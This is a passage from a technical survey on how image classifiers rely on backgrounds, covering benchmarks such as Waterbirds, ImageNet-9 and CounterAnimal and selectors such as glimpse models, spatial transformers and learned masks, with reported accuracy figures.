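The classifier gets 941 of 1,000 images right, an average accuracy of 94.1%. Its worst-group accuracy is 50%, the same as random guessing between the two classes. With both classes weighted equally, accuracy on same-class backgrounds is (98 + 95)/2 = 96.5%. A background from a random class would match half the time, so accuracy on random backgrounds is the unweighted mean of the four groups, 80.75%. The background gap, the difference between the two, is 15.75 points.

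The energy pointing game score is 3/10 = 0.3 for a waterbird on land, while the average over all 1,000 images is 0.56. To interpret such a score, readers need to know the object's size, because a map that spreads its weight evenly over the picture also scores 0.3 if the bird fills 30% of the frame.

Worst-group accuracy is noisy when the group is small. If a classifier scores 50% on a group of 50 images, the standard error is about 7 points, so another classifier that scores 58% on that group is not clearly better.

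Papers also weight the groups differently when averaging accuracy. *UnLearning from Experience to Avoid Spurious Correlations* (2024) weights all groups equally, while *Sufficient Invariant Learning for Distribution Shift* (2022) weights the Waterbirds groups by their shares of the training set. This choice can change the average more than the method under test does. For an early CLIP model, *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) reported accuracies of 99.1% for landbirds on land, 90.5% for landbirds on water, 88.3% for waterbirds on water and 70.1% for waterbirds on land. The average is 87.0% with equal weights and 96.1% with weights based on the training shares.

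### What can distort a score

A pasted object has an edge that no natural photograph contains. All four groups in Waterbirds have such edges, so the edges don't give any one group an advantage, but they may help a learned mask. A selector could find the bird by its cut edge, or by the difference in sharpness between bird and scene, and then fail on real photographs. A mask that does well on Waterbirds should therefore also be tested on unedited photographs.

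Position is another possible shortcut. Photographers tend to put their subject in the middle of the frame, so a fixed mask that keeps the centre and darkens the margins removes much of the background without any learning. Such a mask is a simple baseline for any learned one. Cropping also enlarges the object, and *Corner Cases* (2025) treats the size and position of objects as a separate difficulty for ImageNet-trained models. An improvement from cropping may therefore have little to do with the background.

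Label errors affect some tests more than others. *Bugs in the Data* (2022) found that 12.3% of the wildlife images in ImageNet have the wrong label. In the class for cranes, 22% of the pictures show herons and egrets. This mistake doesn't affect results on ImageNet-9, which puts all of these in a single bird class, but it does affect tests that require the exact ImageNet class. Background labels can be wrong too. *Take One Gram of Neural Features, Get Enhanced Group Robustness* (2022) shows Waterbirds scenes labelled as water that are mostly vegetation or sand, and scenes labelled as land that contain a lot of water. A bird in such a scene counts towards the wrong group.

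#### Tuning on group labels

Waterbirds papers commonly choose a classifier's settings and when to stop training by worst-group accuracy on validation images, which requires a background label for each of those images. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) sorts the methods it compares by how many of these labels they use. Group DRO, which concentrates training on the groups with the largest errors, needs them for training and validation and reaches 91.4% accuracy in the worst group. Just Train Twice, which gives more weight to images that an initial network misclassified, reaches 86.7% and needs them only for validation, though a user whose images have no background labels would lack even those. The two methods have almost the same mean accuracy, at 93.5% and 93.3%.

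Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, examined what happens when such labels are scarce. They re-implemented five methods for correcting a classifier that relies on a false cue. Their five datasets include none of the tests in the table above, but one of them, Squares, is a simple background test. The classifier must decide whether a small red square is dark or bright, and in the training data the brightness of the background is correlated with that of the square.

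For every dataset but one, Delzer and Bender allowed only 800 training and 200 validation images, and each minority group had 8 training images and 2 validation images. In the version of Squares where the cue held for 98% of both classes, an uncorrected network scored 97.5% on the validation images and 1.8% in the worst test group. Two validation images are far too few for tuning, since a group's measured accuracy can only be 0, 50 or 100%. On a task of recognising smiles, Group DRO's worst-group accuracy was 4.8% with the true group labels but 40.8% with partly wrong labels from an automatic procedure. Delzer and Bender think unreliable model selection is the most likely reason for such reversals.

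Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation was the most consistent of the five methods, with the highest mean accuracy over groups in six of nine cases. It alters training images until the classifier's prediction changes, and a teacher judges whether the true class has changed too. If it has not, the method adds the altered image to the training set with its original label. The teacher in these tests was a network trained on balanced data, but in practice a human expert would have to judge the images.

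One of their datasets also has a false cue on the object itself, where a mask cannot remove it. It contains microscope images of ovarian follicles in which a mask already covers the surrounding tissue. The uncorrected network still scored only 48.1% on its worst group, because follicle size correlates with growth stage but is not a valid criterion for it.

#### When the background is not to blame

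In *Concept Regions Matter*, Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025) object that a drop in accuracy between CounterAnimal's two sets of photographs need not come from their backgrounds. A CLIP model misclassified 32.1% of the common set and 46.6% of the counter set. To find out why, they grouped the patches of each image into regions, blocked the model's attention to one region at a time, and measured how much the model's score fell. They attributed an error to the background if the regions that mattered lay mostly there.

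Such errors made up 6.23% of all errors in the common set and 7.26% in the counter set. Multiplying by the error rates gives about 2.0% and 3.4% of the images. By this count, backgrounds explain only 1.4 of the 14.5 points between the two sets. Most errors were confusions between similar animals, such as a jaguar and a cheetah. The count may be too low, because a background can affect which of two similar animals the model chooses even when it attends mainly to the animal.

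*Bringing the Context Back into Object Recognition, Robustly* (2024) supports the same conclusion with a different experiment, which gave a CLIP model the full image, the foreground alone or the background alone. With full images, accuracy was 83.5% on the common set and 68.0% on the counter set, a difference of 15.5 points. With foregrounds alone, the difference was still 13.2 points. The animals in the counter set therefore appear harder to recognise for reasons other than background, such as pose or distance. The way the images were selected may add to the difference, since CounterAnimal's division into two sets depends partly on CLIP's own accuracy. That would also bias a comparison between CLIP and other models, a version of the fault that Wang and colleagues found in the older tests.

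Agarwal and colleagues used an image-editing model to place objects from 33 ImageNet classes in 20 different surroundings each, producing 33,000 images. CLIP still lost accuracy when the background changed, scoring 23.8 points lower on these images than on the original photographs. The loss ranged from almost none for some classes to more than 50 points for others. In a user study in *Concept Regions Matter*, participants rated how well the editing had preserved the objects at 4.86 out of 5. However, the test had no counterpart to Mixed-Same, so some of the loss may come from the editing.

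Backgrounds can also help a classifier identify an object. On a version of Hard ImageNet, the CLIP model in *Bringing the Context Back* correctly classified 86.5% of full images, 86.0% of foregrounds and 81.3% of backgrounds. Combining its answers for the foreground and the full image raised accuracy to 89.3%. The same combination raised accuracy by 2.2 points on CounterAnimal's common set and did not lower it on the counter set. When an object is small, blurred or half hidden, its surroundings may be the best evidence of what it is, so a classifier whose mask always removes them will misclassify some images that an ordinary classifier gets right. Whether those errors are acceptable depends on how likely the surroundings are to change in use.

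### Scores in 2025 and 2026

Models pretrained on large datasets still lose accuracy on these tests. In *LeVLJEPA*, Kuhn, Serra and colleagues (2026) trained three image encoders, the parts of a model that turn images into features, on about 92 million pairs of images and captions. The encoders differed only in their training objective. A simple classifier was then trained on top of each encoder using the original ImageNet-9 photographs. The classifiers scored between 96.0% and 97.0% on original test images but between 77.3% and 79.8% on Mixed-Rand.

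Kuhn and colleagues conclude that their own objective, LeVLJEPA, is the least sensitive to backgrounds, because its accuracy falls least from the originals to Mixed-Rand. But it has no such lead on the background gap, which allows for the effects of pasting. The gap is 11.3 points for LeVLJEPA, 11.1 for the SigLIP objective and 12.1 for the CLIP objective. With some 4,000 test images, a single accuracy near 80% has a standard error of about 0.6 points, so the ImageNet-9 results do not clearly separate the three. All three still rely on backgrounds, though their gaps are a little smaller than the 14.3 points of the 2020 ResNet-50 trained on the same nine classes.

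Whether Waterbirds is still a useful test depends on the version used. In *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, Zaazou and Thomas (2026) tested CLIP and the newer, related model SigLIP 2. The table gives worst-group accuracy. "Zero-shot" means without training on the task. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on the model's unchanged features. DFR retrains only a network's last layer, using data with equal numbers from each group. BAP is Zaazou and Thomas's method.

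| Worst-group accuracy | CLIP, 95% | CLIP, 100% | SigLIP 2, 95% | SigLIP 2, 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 51.3% | 51.3% | 50.9% | 50.9% |
| Linear probe | 61.6% | 24.5% | 67.4% | 21.9% |
| DFR | 91.3% | not applicable | 92.2% | not applicable |
| BAP, then linear probe | 92.1% | 91.8% | 93.2% | 92.7% |

In the 95% version, the best methods are now within about a point of each other, roughly the variation between repeated runs. In the 100% version, ordinary probes fall far below chance in the worst group, and BAP is the first method to exceed 90%. It pastes each bird onto many random backgrounds, averages the resulting features, and trains the encoder to produce that average whatever the background. A control trained on the same composite images with ordinary class labels reached 71.4% with CLIP and 76.8% with SigLIP 2, so pasting alone doesn't explain the result.

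BAP's training images come from CUB and a version of Places, the same sources as Waterbirds, and have the same cut-and-paste look. Zaazou and Thomas therefore also tested on pairs of similar birds from CounterAnimal, using training data in which a false cue always matched the label. Worst-group accuracy was more than 10 points higher than with the original encoders, so at least part of the benefit carries over to unedited photographs.

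Models that share a name can also score very differently. The CLIP model of 2022 scored 70.1% in its worst Waterbirds group, and the one that Zaazou and Thomas used scored 51.3% without training on the task. Papers that compare a new mask with "CLIP" need to state the exact model and the text descriptions it received.

In *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024) proposed three conditions for a valid test. Ordinary training must fail unevenly across groups, different methods must get different scores, and the test must rank methods much as other tests do when the false cue causes similar difficulty in them. Waterbirds met all three. On MetaShift's cats and dogs, the methods' worst-group accuracies had a standard deviation of only about 3 points, compared with 5.3 on Waterbirds. ImageNetBG met none of the conditions, but it contains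 only the unedited ImageNet-9 photographs, without background labels, so this result doesn't apply to Mixed-Same and Mixed-Rand.

Methods rank differently even across valid tests. In published results that Bell and colleagues compared, the best method on Waterbirds was the second worst on NICO++, a set of photographs of objects in six contexts, such as grass, water and dim light. For a new dataset, they suggest choosing the most similar test. They judge similarity by how much a network improves in its worst group when training gives small groups more weight. In five of eight trials, the method that did best on the most similar test did better on the new dataset than the method with the best average over all valid tests.

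A new mask has the most room to show a difference on UrbanCars and the 100% version of Waterbirds. The vision-language models that Sarridis and colleagues tested on UrbanCars were still far from perfect in the worst group. Comparing results on Mixed-Same and Mixed-Rand controls for the effect of pasting. CounterAnimal is a useful addition because its photographs are unedited, provided that the tester also runs it with the backgrounds removed to see how much of the accuracy gap remains.

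## Cropping and zooming: glimpse models and spatial transformers

A crop takes only a few numbers to describe: two for its centre, one or two for its size and perhaps one for an angle. A selector that outputs a crop therefore has much less to learn than one that outputs a weight for every pixel. Training it is still hard, because most datasets give the class of each image but not the position of the object, so the selector has to learn where to crop from how well the predictor classifies the crop.

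Researchers found two ways of doing this in 2014 and 2015. One is to try out locations at random and make those that lead to correct answers more likely. The other is to make the contents of the crop change smoothly as the crop moves, so that backpropagation, the usual training method for neural networks, can adjust its position. (Backpropagation computes how a small change in each of the network's weights would affect the loss, a measure of its error.)

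### The Recurrent Attention Model

The Recurrent Attention Model (RAM) of Mnih and colleagues never receives the whole image at full resolution. It takes a fixed number of glimpses, the first at a random location, and repeats the same steps for each one:

1. The sensor cuts out several square patches centred on the current location. The first is 12 pixels wide and each further one is twice as wide as the last. The sensor then shrinks them all to 12×12 pixels, so only the innermost patch keeps its full detail.
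2. A small network combines the patches with the coordinates of the location and outputs a vector of 256 numbers.
3. A recurrent network, which carries a state from one step to the next, updates its state from this vector and its previous state. The state accumulates information from all the glimpses so far.
4. A location network computes a position from the state. The model draws its next location at random from a normal distribution centred on that position, with a fixed variance.

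After the last glimpse, a classifier names the digit from the final state.

On a 60×60 canvas, each RAM glimpse used three patches, the widest covering up to 64% of the canvas, so some clutter still reaches the classifier, though blurred. Eight such glimpses contain 3,456 values, almost as many as the image's 3,600 pixels, so the model reduces the input only slightly at this size.

The classifier and the recurrent network learn by backpropagation, but the location network can't. The sensor copies the same pixels if the chosen position moves by a tenth of a pixel, and a different set if it moves by a whole pixel. The derivative of the loss with respect to the position is therefore zero or undefined, so it doesn't indicate which way to move.

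Mnih and colleagues instead used REINFORCE, a rule from reinforcement learning. The model receives a reward R of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. For a single glimpse, let p(l) be the probability of choosing location l. The expected reward is J = Σ p(l)·R(l), and its gradient with respect to the location network's weights is

∇J = Σ ∇p(l)·R(l) = Σ p(l)·R(l)·∇log p(l)

The second step holds because ∇log p = ∇p/p. The result is an average over locations drawn from p and contains no derivative of R, so the model can estimate it by drawing locations and recording the rewards. With several glimpses, the estimate multiplies the reward by the sum of their ∇log p terms.

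This estimate is noisy, because the model sometimes answers correctly despite a useless glimpse. RAM therefore replaces R with R − b, where the baseline b is a learned prediction of the reward. This can make the noise much smaller without changing the average, because the probabilities always add up to 1 and so Σ ∇p(l) is zero.

Some invented numbers show the effect on one coordinate. For a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the derivative of log p(l) with respect to μ is (l − μ)/σ². Suppose that μ = 0.2, σ = 0.1, the model draws l = 0.3, and the baseline is 0.8. The derivative is 0.1/0.01 = 10. After a correct answer, the update is (1 − 0.8) × 10 = 2, which moves the mean towards 0.3. After a wrong answer, it is (0 − 0.8) × 10 = −8, which moves the mean away from 0.3. The update is larger after a wrong answer because the baseline, which estimates the expected reward,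 is closer to 1 than to 0.

On 60×60 canvases with four digit fragments, RAM misclassified 7.1% of images with four glimpses and 5.23% with eight, compared with 7.83% for the convolutional baseline. On 100×100 canvases with eight fragments, RAM misclassified 10.83% with eight glimpses, and the baseline misclassified 16.51%. RAM made fewer errors in both settings, but its error rate with eight glimpses roughly doubled, as did the baseline's. The larger canvas may account for part of the increase.

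RAM looks slightly better when clutter is added without changing the canvas size. On 60×60 canvases with no fragments, RAM's error was about 1.8% and the baseline's was 2.31%. Adding four fragments multiplied RAM's error by about 2.8 and the baseline's by about 3.4. RAM's advantage on the cluttered images was 2.6 percentage points, but it already led by about half a point without clutter.

### DRAW's smooth window

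In *DRAW*, Gregor, Danihelka and colleagues (2015) replaced the hard patch with a grid of overlapping, blurred sampling points. They designed the model to generate images but also tested its reading mechanism as a classifier on cluttered digits.

Five numbers describe the window: the horizontal and vertical position of its centre (gX and gY), the spacing δ between sampling points, their blur σ, and an overall brightness factor γ. For an N×N grid, the horizontal position of the i-th column of points is

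μᵢ = gX + (i − N/2 − 0.5)·δ

With N = 12, gX = 50 and δ = 2, the columns run from 39 to 61. A larger δ covers more of the image at lower resolution, so the network can zoom as well as move, while RAM can only move.

Each point returns a weighted average of the image. The horizontal weight of pixel column a is proportional to exp(−(a − μᵢ)²/2σ²), a bell curve centred on μᵢ, and the vertical weights follow the same formula. The weights change smoothly when the grid moves, so the loss has a useful derivative with respect to all five numbers, without the need for random trials. A larger σ lets more distant pixels influence the gradient. A pixel 10 columns from the centre has about 4% of the central pixel's weight when σ = 4, compared with practically none when σ = 1.

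On 100×100 canvases, this model misclassified 4.18% of images with four glimpses and 3.36% with eight, though it used only one 12×12 patch per glimpse and RAM used four. Gregor and colleagues give error rates of 8.11% for RAM with eight glimpses and 14.35% for the convolutional network, while Mnih and colleagues reported higher rates of 10.83% and 16.51%. The model with DRAW's window has a much lower error rate than either by both sets of figures. But smooth gradients may not explain the whole improvement, because the model could also zoom and had a more powerful recurrent network, an LSTM.

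### The spatial transformer

*Spatial Transformer Networks* (Jaderberg, Simonyan and colleagues, 2015) introduced a more general module that crops, zooms, rotates or skews an image in a single step. It has three parts.

The localisation network takes the image and outputs the parameters of a transformation. A general affine transformation has six parameters, while a plain crop has three, the scale s and the shifts tx and ty.

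The grid generator works out where each pixel of the output should come from. It uses coordinates that run from −1 to 1 across both the output and the input. For a plain crop, the output point (u, v) comes from the input point

x = s·u + tx

y = s·v + ty

With s = 0.4, tx = 0.5 and ty = −0.25, the output corner (−1, −1) maps to (0.1, −0.65) in the input, and (1, 1) maps to (0.9, 0.15). The crop is 0.4 times as wide and as high as the image, so it keeps 0.4² = 16% of the area. If −1 marks the left and top edges, the crop from a 60×60 image is a 24×24-pixel window towards the upper right. A scale below 1 enlarges the object because the mapping runs from output to input.

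The sampler then reads the input at these points, which usually fall between pixels. Bilinear sampling takes a weighted average of the four nearest pixels:

V = Σ U(m, n)·max(0, 1 − |x − m|)·max(0, 1 − |y − n|)

Here U(m, n) is the input value in column m and row n, and x and y are in pixels. Along a single row, the output at x = 10.3 is 0.7 times the value of pixel 10 plus 0.3 times the value of pixel 11. If those values are 0.2 and 0.9, the output is 0.14 + 0.27 = 0.41. Moving the point to the right raises the output by 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7 per pixel.

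This slope carries the training signal to the localisation network. Backpropagation gives ∂L/∂V, the effect of each output pixel on the loss L. Apart from a constant that converts pixels into the coordinates above, the chain rule then gives

∂L/∂tx = Σ ∂L/∂V · ∂V/∂x

∂L/∂s = Σ ∂L/∂V · (u·∂V/∂x + v·∂V/∂y)

where the sums run over all output pixels. If brighter values on the left strokes of a digit would help the classifier, for example, these sums show whether a small shift or zoom would provide them. Backpropagation continues from tx, ty and s into the localisation network's weights. Jaderberg and colleagues set those weights so that training starts with the whole image as the crop. The digit is therefore in view from the beginning, and the network only has to learn to close in on it.

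### How much cropping helps against clutter

Jaderberg and colleagues tested the module on 60×60 canvases with six 6×6-pixel fragments, whereas RAM's test used four 8×8 fragments. A convolutional network misclassified 3.5% of images without a spatial transformer and 1.7% with one. Their plain network did better than RAM's 5.23%, which probably reflects RAM's weak baseline more than the difference in clutter. That baseline had one convolutional layer, while Jaderberg and colleagues used two with pooling. Fully connected networks misclassified 13.2% of images in both studies, which suggests that the two kinds of clutter are about equally hard.

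Later baselines were stronger still. Finnveden, Jansson and Lindeberg (2020), in *Understanding when spatial transformer networks do not support invariance*, generated clutter by the same recipe and averaged ten training runs. Their plain network misclassified 1.61% of images and the one with a spatial transformer 1.10%, with about a sixth of the parameters used in 2015. The plain network thus matched the 2015 spatial transformer, and the advantage of cropping shrank from 1.8 percentage points to 0.5. The transformer also centred the digits consistently. The final positions varied by only about 1.2 pixels, so it did find the digit in most images.

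Cropping helps a weak classifier most. In *A Reinforcement Learning Approach for Sequential Spatial Transformer Networks*, Azimi, Raue and colleagues (2021) used digits on 80×80 canvases. A spatial transformer raised a small fully connected network's accuracy from 54.01% to 94.49%, but a small convolutional network's only from 95.94% to 97.72%. With items of clothing instead of digits, the convolutional network improved from 72.40% to 77.38%.

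Several models combine a spatial transformer with a recurrent network so that they can crop an image more than once. In *Recurrent Spatial Transformer Networks*, Sønderby and colleagues (2015) placed three digits and eight fragments on each 100×100 canvas. Their model, which crops once for each digit, misclassified 1.5% of digits, compared with 2.0% for a network with a single crop and 2.9% for a plain convolutional network.

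EDRAM has the lowest error on 100×100 canvases with one digit, misclassifying 0.6% of images. *Enriched Deep Recurrent Visual Attention Model for Multiple Object Recognition* (Ablavatski, Lu and Cai, 2017) describes the model, which takes six glimpses of 26×26 pixels. RAM and the spatial transformer learned from class labels alone, but EDRAM was also given the correct crop for each training image, and its loss included the squared difference between the predicted and correct crop parameters. Its result therefore shows what cropping can achieve when someone has marked the objects in the training set. The paper also lists the spatial transformer's 1.7% error beside EDRAM's, although that figure comes from the smaller canvas with different clutter.

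| Study | Canvas | Model with cropping | Its error | Convolutional network's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mnih and colleagues | 60×60, 4 fragments | RAM, 8 glimpses | 5.23% | 7.83% |
| Mnih and colleagues | 100×100, 8 fragments | RAM, 8 glimpses | 10.83% | 16.51% |
| Gregor and colleagues | 100×100, 8 fragments | DRAW's window, 8 glimpses | 3.36% | 14.35% |
| Jaderberg and colleagues | 60×60, 6 fragments | Spatial transformer | 1.7% | 3.5% |
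| Finnveden and colleagues | 60×60, 6 fragments | Spatial transformer | 1.10% | 1.61% |
| Azimi and colleagues | 80×80 | Spatial transformer | 2.28% | 4.06% |
| Sønderby and colleagues | 100×100, 3 digits, 8 fragments | Recurrent spatial transformer | 1.5% | 2.9% |

The rows differ in clutter, canvas and training, so only comparisons within a row mean much. Apart from the DRAW result, the cropping model made a third to a half fewer errors than the convolutional network in every row. But all these models were trained and tested on the same kind of clutter, so the results don't show whether cropping helps with unfamiliar kinds.

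### House numbers with wider crops

The Street View House Numbers dataset is a similar test on real photographs. Each picture shows a house number of one to five digits, and an answer is correct only if every digit is right. Researchers usually crop the photographs tightly around the number, and a looser crop includes more of the background, such as walls, doors and fences.

Jaderberg and colleagues compared crops 64 and 128 pixels wide. With the wider crop, the error of their plain convolutional network rose from 4.0% to 5.6%, while the error of a network with one spatial transformer at the input rose only from 3.7% to 3.9%. The single transformer's advantage grew from 0.3 to 1.7 percentage points, which is good evidence that it helped with the extra background and not just with the digits. A version with four transformers, three of them deeper in the network, went from 3.6% to 3.9%. These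 are averages of two training runs, so the 0.1-point difference between the two transformer versions at 64 pixels means little.

Ba, Mnih and Kavukcuoglu (2014), in *Multiple Object Recognition with Visual Attention*, tested whether DRAM, a larger successor to RAM, could handle wider crops than the tight ones it was trained on. They enlarged the crops from 54 to 110 pixels while keeping the digits the same size. DRAM first ran on the wide image, then cropped a 54×54 region around where it had looked and ran again on that. Without retraining, its error rose only from 5.1% to 5.7%.

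A convolutional network with 4.11% error on tight crops had 50% error on wide crops without retraining. This comparison overstates the effect of the background, because the network apparently received the wide crops shrunk to its usual input size, which halved the size of the digits. After retraining on wide crops, its error was 5.60%. The best DRAM result was 4.46%. It came from a pair of models, one reading left to right and the other right to left, that Ba and colleagues had also trained further on wide crops.

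DRAM also needed less computation on the wide pictures. A single model used at most 0.2 billion operations, compared with 8.5 billion for the convolutional network. The pair of DRAM models used 2.2 billion with averaging over repeated runs, the method behind Ba and colleagues' best result on tight crops.

DRAM starts with a small, blurred version of the whole picture, which helps it choose its first glimpse. The classifier could learn to answer from this overview and ignore the glimpses, a concern for any selector. Ba and colleagues therefore connected the overview only to the upper of two recurrent layers, which chooses the locations, and the classifier only to the lower one. On canvases with two digits and clutter, the overview cut the error from 7% to 5%.

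### One window for several objects

A single crop has to contain everything the predictor needs. If three digits lie on a slope, the crop must include all three and any clutter between them, so it can't enlarge any one digit much. Sønderby and colleagues showed this by reducing the size of the crop's output. When the output was a third as wide as the image, the network with one crop misread 2.9% of digits, while the recurrent model, which could use the whole output for one digit at a time, misread 1.8%. At a quarter of the width, the error rates were 5.3% and 2.3%.

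Too large an output also hurt accuracy. When the output was as large as the input, the single-crop network misread 4.4% of digits, compared with 2.9% for the network without cropping. Sønderby and colleagues found that their model zoomed in more when the output was smaller than the input. Limiting the output size encourages zooming because the selector can then preserve detail in one region only by leaving out the rest of the image.

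Another remedy is to use several spatial transformers side by side, but their number limits how many objects the network can handle. Jaderberg and colleagues tried this on CUB, the dataset of bird photographs from which Waterbirds takes its birds. With two transformers, one learned to find heads and the other learned to find bodies, without part labels. Accuracy rose from 82.3% to 83.1%, and to 83.9% when the transformers cropped from photographs with twice the resolution, so half of the total gain came with the extra detail. Using several transformers also doesn't determine which of two competing objects to crop.

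### Short-sighted gradients and unstable training

The slope of a bilinear sample depends only on the four pixels around it. If a sampling point lies on an empty part of the canvas, all four are black and the slope is zero, even if the digit is 5 pixels away. If the point lies on a fragment of clutter, the slope gives the direction to shift the crop relative to that fragment. A crop that has already narrowed to the wrong part of the image may therefore never move to the digit. Starting from the whole image reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

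*Linearized Multi-Sampling for Differentiable Image Transformation* (2019) argues that bilinear sampling gives poor gradients and replaces them with gradients based on several samples. The replacement fits into existing spatial transformers and improved their results. To save computation, a user can switch back to bilinear sampling after training, but then has to fine-tune the classifier.

Azimi and colleagues returned to reinforcement learning. Their selector builds a crop in up to 40 steps, each of which shifts the view by 4 pixels, rotates it by 10 degrees, leaves it unchanged or zooms in. The reward is the drop in the classifier's loss after each step. With a convolutional classifier, this method reached 98.29% accuracy on cluttered digits and 83.27% on cluttered clothing, compared with 97.72% and 77.38% for an ordinary spatial transformer. Without a memory of its earlier steps, the selector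 reached 95.82% on digits, no better than with no cropping.

Repeated cropping can also work with ordinary gradients. *Hierarchical Spatial Transformer Network* (Shu, Chen and colleagues, 2018) reports 97.03% accuracy on cluttered digits for one affine transformation and 98.17% for a chain of four. Its own method, which follows an affine transformation with a warp that moves each pixel separately, reached 99.10%. But Finnveden and colleagues found that a second round helped on house numbers only when the localisation network could already use more complex features.

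The selector and the predictor also change together during training, which can destabilise both. If the crop jumps, the predictor receives unfamiliar images, and its errors give the selector misleading gradients. To reduce this risk, researchers usually train the localisation network more slowly. Jaderberg and colleagues used a tenth of the normal learning rate for house numbers and a ten-thousandth for birds. Ba and colleagues found that the glimpse model DRAM was very sensitive to the scale that converts its location outputs into pixels, and they recommend setting that scale to about 15% of the image width.

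A larger localisation network can increase the error. Finnveden and colleagues got 3.48% error on house numbers when the network had three convolutional layers of its own, and 3.76% when it had eight. The error fell to 3.26% when it shared eight layers with the classifier. Shared layers learn directly from the classification loss, so they don't depend on the weak signal that comes back through the sampler.

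### Aliasing

Bilinear sampling can also skip parts of the image. If a spatial transformer shrinks a whole 100×100 image to 25×25, its sampling points are about 4 pixels apart, and each reads only the 2×2 block of pixels around it. The output depends on only about a quarter of the pixels, so a thin stroke can be missed. This effect, called aliasing, also makes the output fluctuate when the crop moves slightly.

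Aliasing matters most when the crop is large, as it is at the start of training, and disappears once the crop is small enough that the sampling points are about a pixel apart. In their clutter test, Jaderberg and colleagues sampled at full resolution and then averaged neighbouring outputs to halve the size. DRAW's window can avoid aliasing by increasing its blur along with its spacing.

### Cropping features instead of the image

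Jaderberg and colleagues suggested that a spatial transformer could be placed anywhere in a network, including after several convolutional layers, where it could use more complex features to decide where to crop without extra computation. Finnveden and colleagues showed that a transformer placed after convolutional layers generally can't undo a rotation or a change of scale.

To illustrate their argument, suppose a network has one feature map that responds to the letter W and another that responds to M. Turning the image upside down changes a W into an M, so the response moves from the first map to the second. A spatial transformer can rotate both maps back, but it can't move the response between them. Changes of scale are also a problem. A kernel that covers a whole object at one size covers only part of it when the object is larger, so the feature values change, and resizing the map doesn't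 restore them. Shifts cause neither problem, because convolution applies the same kernels everywhere. *Inability of spatial transformations of CNN feature maps to support invariant recognition* (2020) extends the proof to networks with many layers.

The experiments agree with the theory. On digits rotated by up to 90 degrees either way, the final angles had a standard deviation of 23.2 degrees with a transformer at the input and 47.2 degrees with one after the first layer. The second figure is only slightly below the roughly 52 degrees from the random rotation alone. On shifted digits with clutter, the two placements were almost equally good, with errors of 1.10% and 1.16%.

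On house numbers, transforming deeper features produced higher error. A network without a transformer had an error of 3.88%. Transforming the features after three layers lowered it to 3.70%, but the error was 3.91% after six layers and 4.00% after eight. The last figure excludes a run that failed with more than 99% error. The network with eight shared layers that reached 3.26% also used deep features to choose the crop, but applied it to the original image. This design is better for a crop that has to zoom, and it keeps the background from leaking into the crop through receptive fields.

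### A soft rectangle

A selector can also predict a rectangle without resampling anything. Nguyen, Gamboa and colleagues (2025), in *Convolutional Rectangular Attention Module*, predict a rectangle's centre, height, width and angle, and use it as a soft mask on a feature map. Along one axis, the mask's weight at position t is

Λ(6·(1 − ((t − μ)/σ)²))

where μ is the centre, σ is half the rectangle's extent, and Λ is the sigmoid function, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. The weight is nearly 1 at the centre, 0.5 at the edge and practically 0 at twice that distance. The full mask multiplies the weights for the two axes. Because every position has a smooth weight, gradients can reach the five parameters without a sampler.

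The module was tested on photographs of 37 breeds of cats and dogs, with two networks and three ways of dividing the data. It raised average accuracy in all six cases, by 0.3 to 0.7 points. A mask with a separate weight for each location, tested for comparison, lowered accuracy in four of the six. The module's gains are about as large as the variation between runs, but chance alone is unlikely to explain a gain in every case. The photographs had ordinary backgrounds, so these tests give little evidence about robustness to clutter or to a changed background.

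The module's design also limits how much it can suppress backgrounds. It adds the masked features to the original ones instead of replacing them, so features outside the rectangle keep their full value. Nguyen and colleagues also scale up the mask when the rectangle is small. If the rectangle covers a quarter of the feature map, features inside it count about five times as much as those outside, but the outside is three times as large and still holds 3/8 of the total weight. They kept the original features because a badly placed rectangle would otherwise cut the earlier layers off from useful training signals. A builder who wants to exclude the background could remove the original features from the sum, but would then need another way to solve that training problem.

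## Masks learned from class labels

A mask with a separate weight for every location can follow the outline of a bird or a handwritten digit, which a rectangle cannot do. Many designs learn such a mask from class labels alone. Backpropagation adjusts the selector and the predictor together to reduce the classification loss, so nobody has to outline an object. However, because this loss does not penalize large masks, the learned weights often stay near 1 across the whole image.

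### A small mask layer for digits

Nouwens, who built the dataset of digits on photographs, used it to test a very small mask layer. The layer contains three convolutions. The first two have six 3×3 kernels each, and the third outputs a single channel, which a sigmoid converts into weights between 0 and 1. The layer multiplies the image by these weights and passes the result to LeNet-5. It adds about 550 parameters to LeNet-5's 62,010, or 0.9%, and has no separate loss. Each weight depends on a window of only 7×7 pixels, which can contain part of a stroke but not a whole digit.

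Multiplying a pixel by a weight below 1 darkens it. A black digit has the value 0 and stays at 0 whatever the weight, so this layer can only make the background look more like the digit. For example, a weight of 0.25 reduces the difference between a background pixel of 0.4 and the digit from 0.4 to 0.1. Weights near 0 would erase the digit's outline, so the classification loss keeps the weights high. Nouwens found weights close to 1 everywhere and no gain in accuracy.

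Nouwens then changed the colour that masking moves pixels towards by adding a constant c before multiplying by the mask, so that each pixel x becomes (x + c)·m. A fully masked pixel is always 0. With c = −1, black is −1 and white is 0, so masking moves the background towards white and away from a black digit. On black digits, layers with a negative constant beat the plain network once each digit had more than about eight training backgrounds, but layers with a zero or positive constant did not. On white digits, zero and positive constants helped and negative ones mostly didn't, except for c = −0.5, which masks towards mid-grey and helped with both black and white digits. On magenta digits, only c = 1 gave a clear improvement, partly because the plain network already did well.

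On black digits, a positive constant brought no gain, which doesn't fit this explanation. With c = 1, a black digit has the value 1 and a fully masked background has the value 0, so the two should be easy to tell apart, and the masks of layers with nonzero constants did show the digit clearly. A possible reason is that the background has to pass through the digit's value as it is masked. A background pixel of 0.4 becomes 1.4, and as its weight falls, it matches the digit at 1 before dropping below it. Darkening the digit is easier and makes it stand out, but leaves the background as varied as before.

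When each digit had four or fewer background photographs, the masks were almost uniform whatever the constant. With so few photographs to memorise, the network gained nothing by removing them. The layer helped only when the backgrounds were varied enough that even the plain network learned some digit shapes.

Replacing 80% of the pixels in each training image with random colours, without using a mask, also raised accuracy on new photographs. Milder noise that kept part of each pixel's original value did not. Random pixel replacement adds no parameters, so a comparison of mask layers should include it as a baseline.

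### When the classification loss closes a mask

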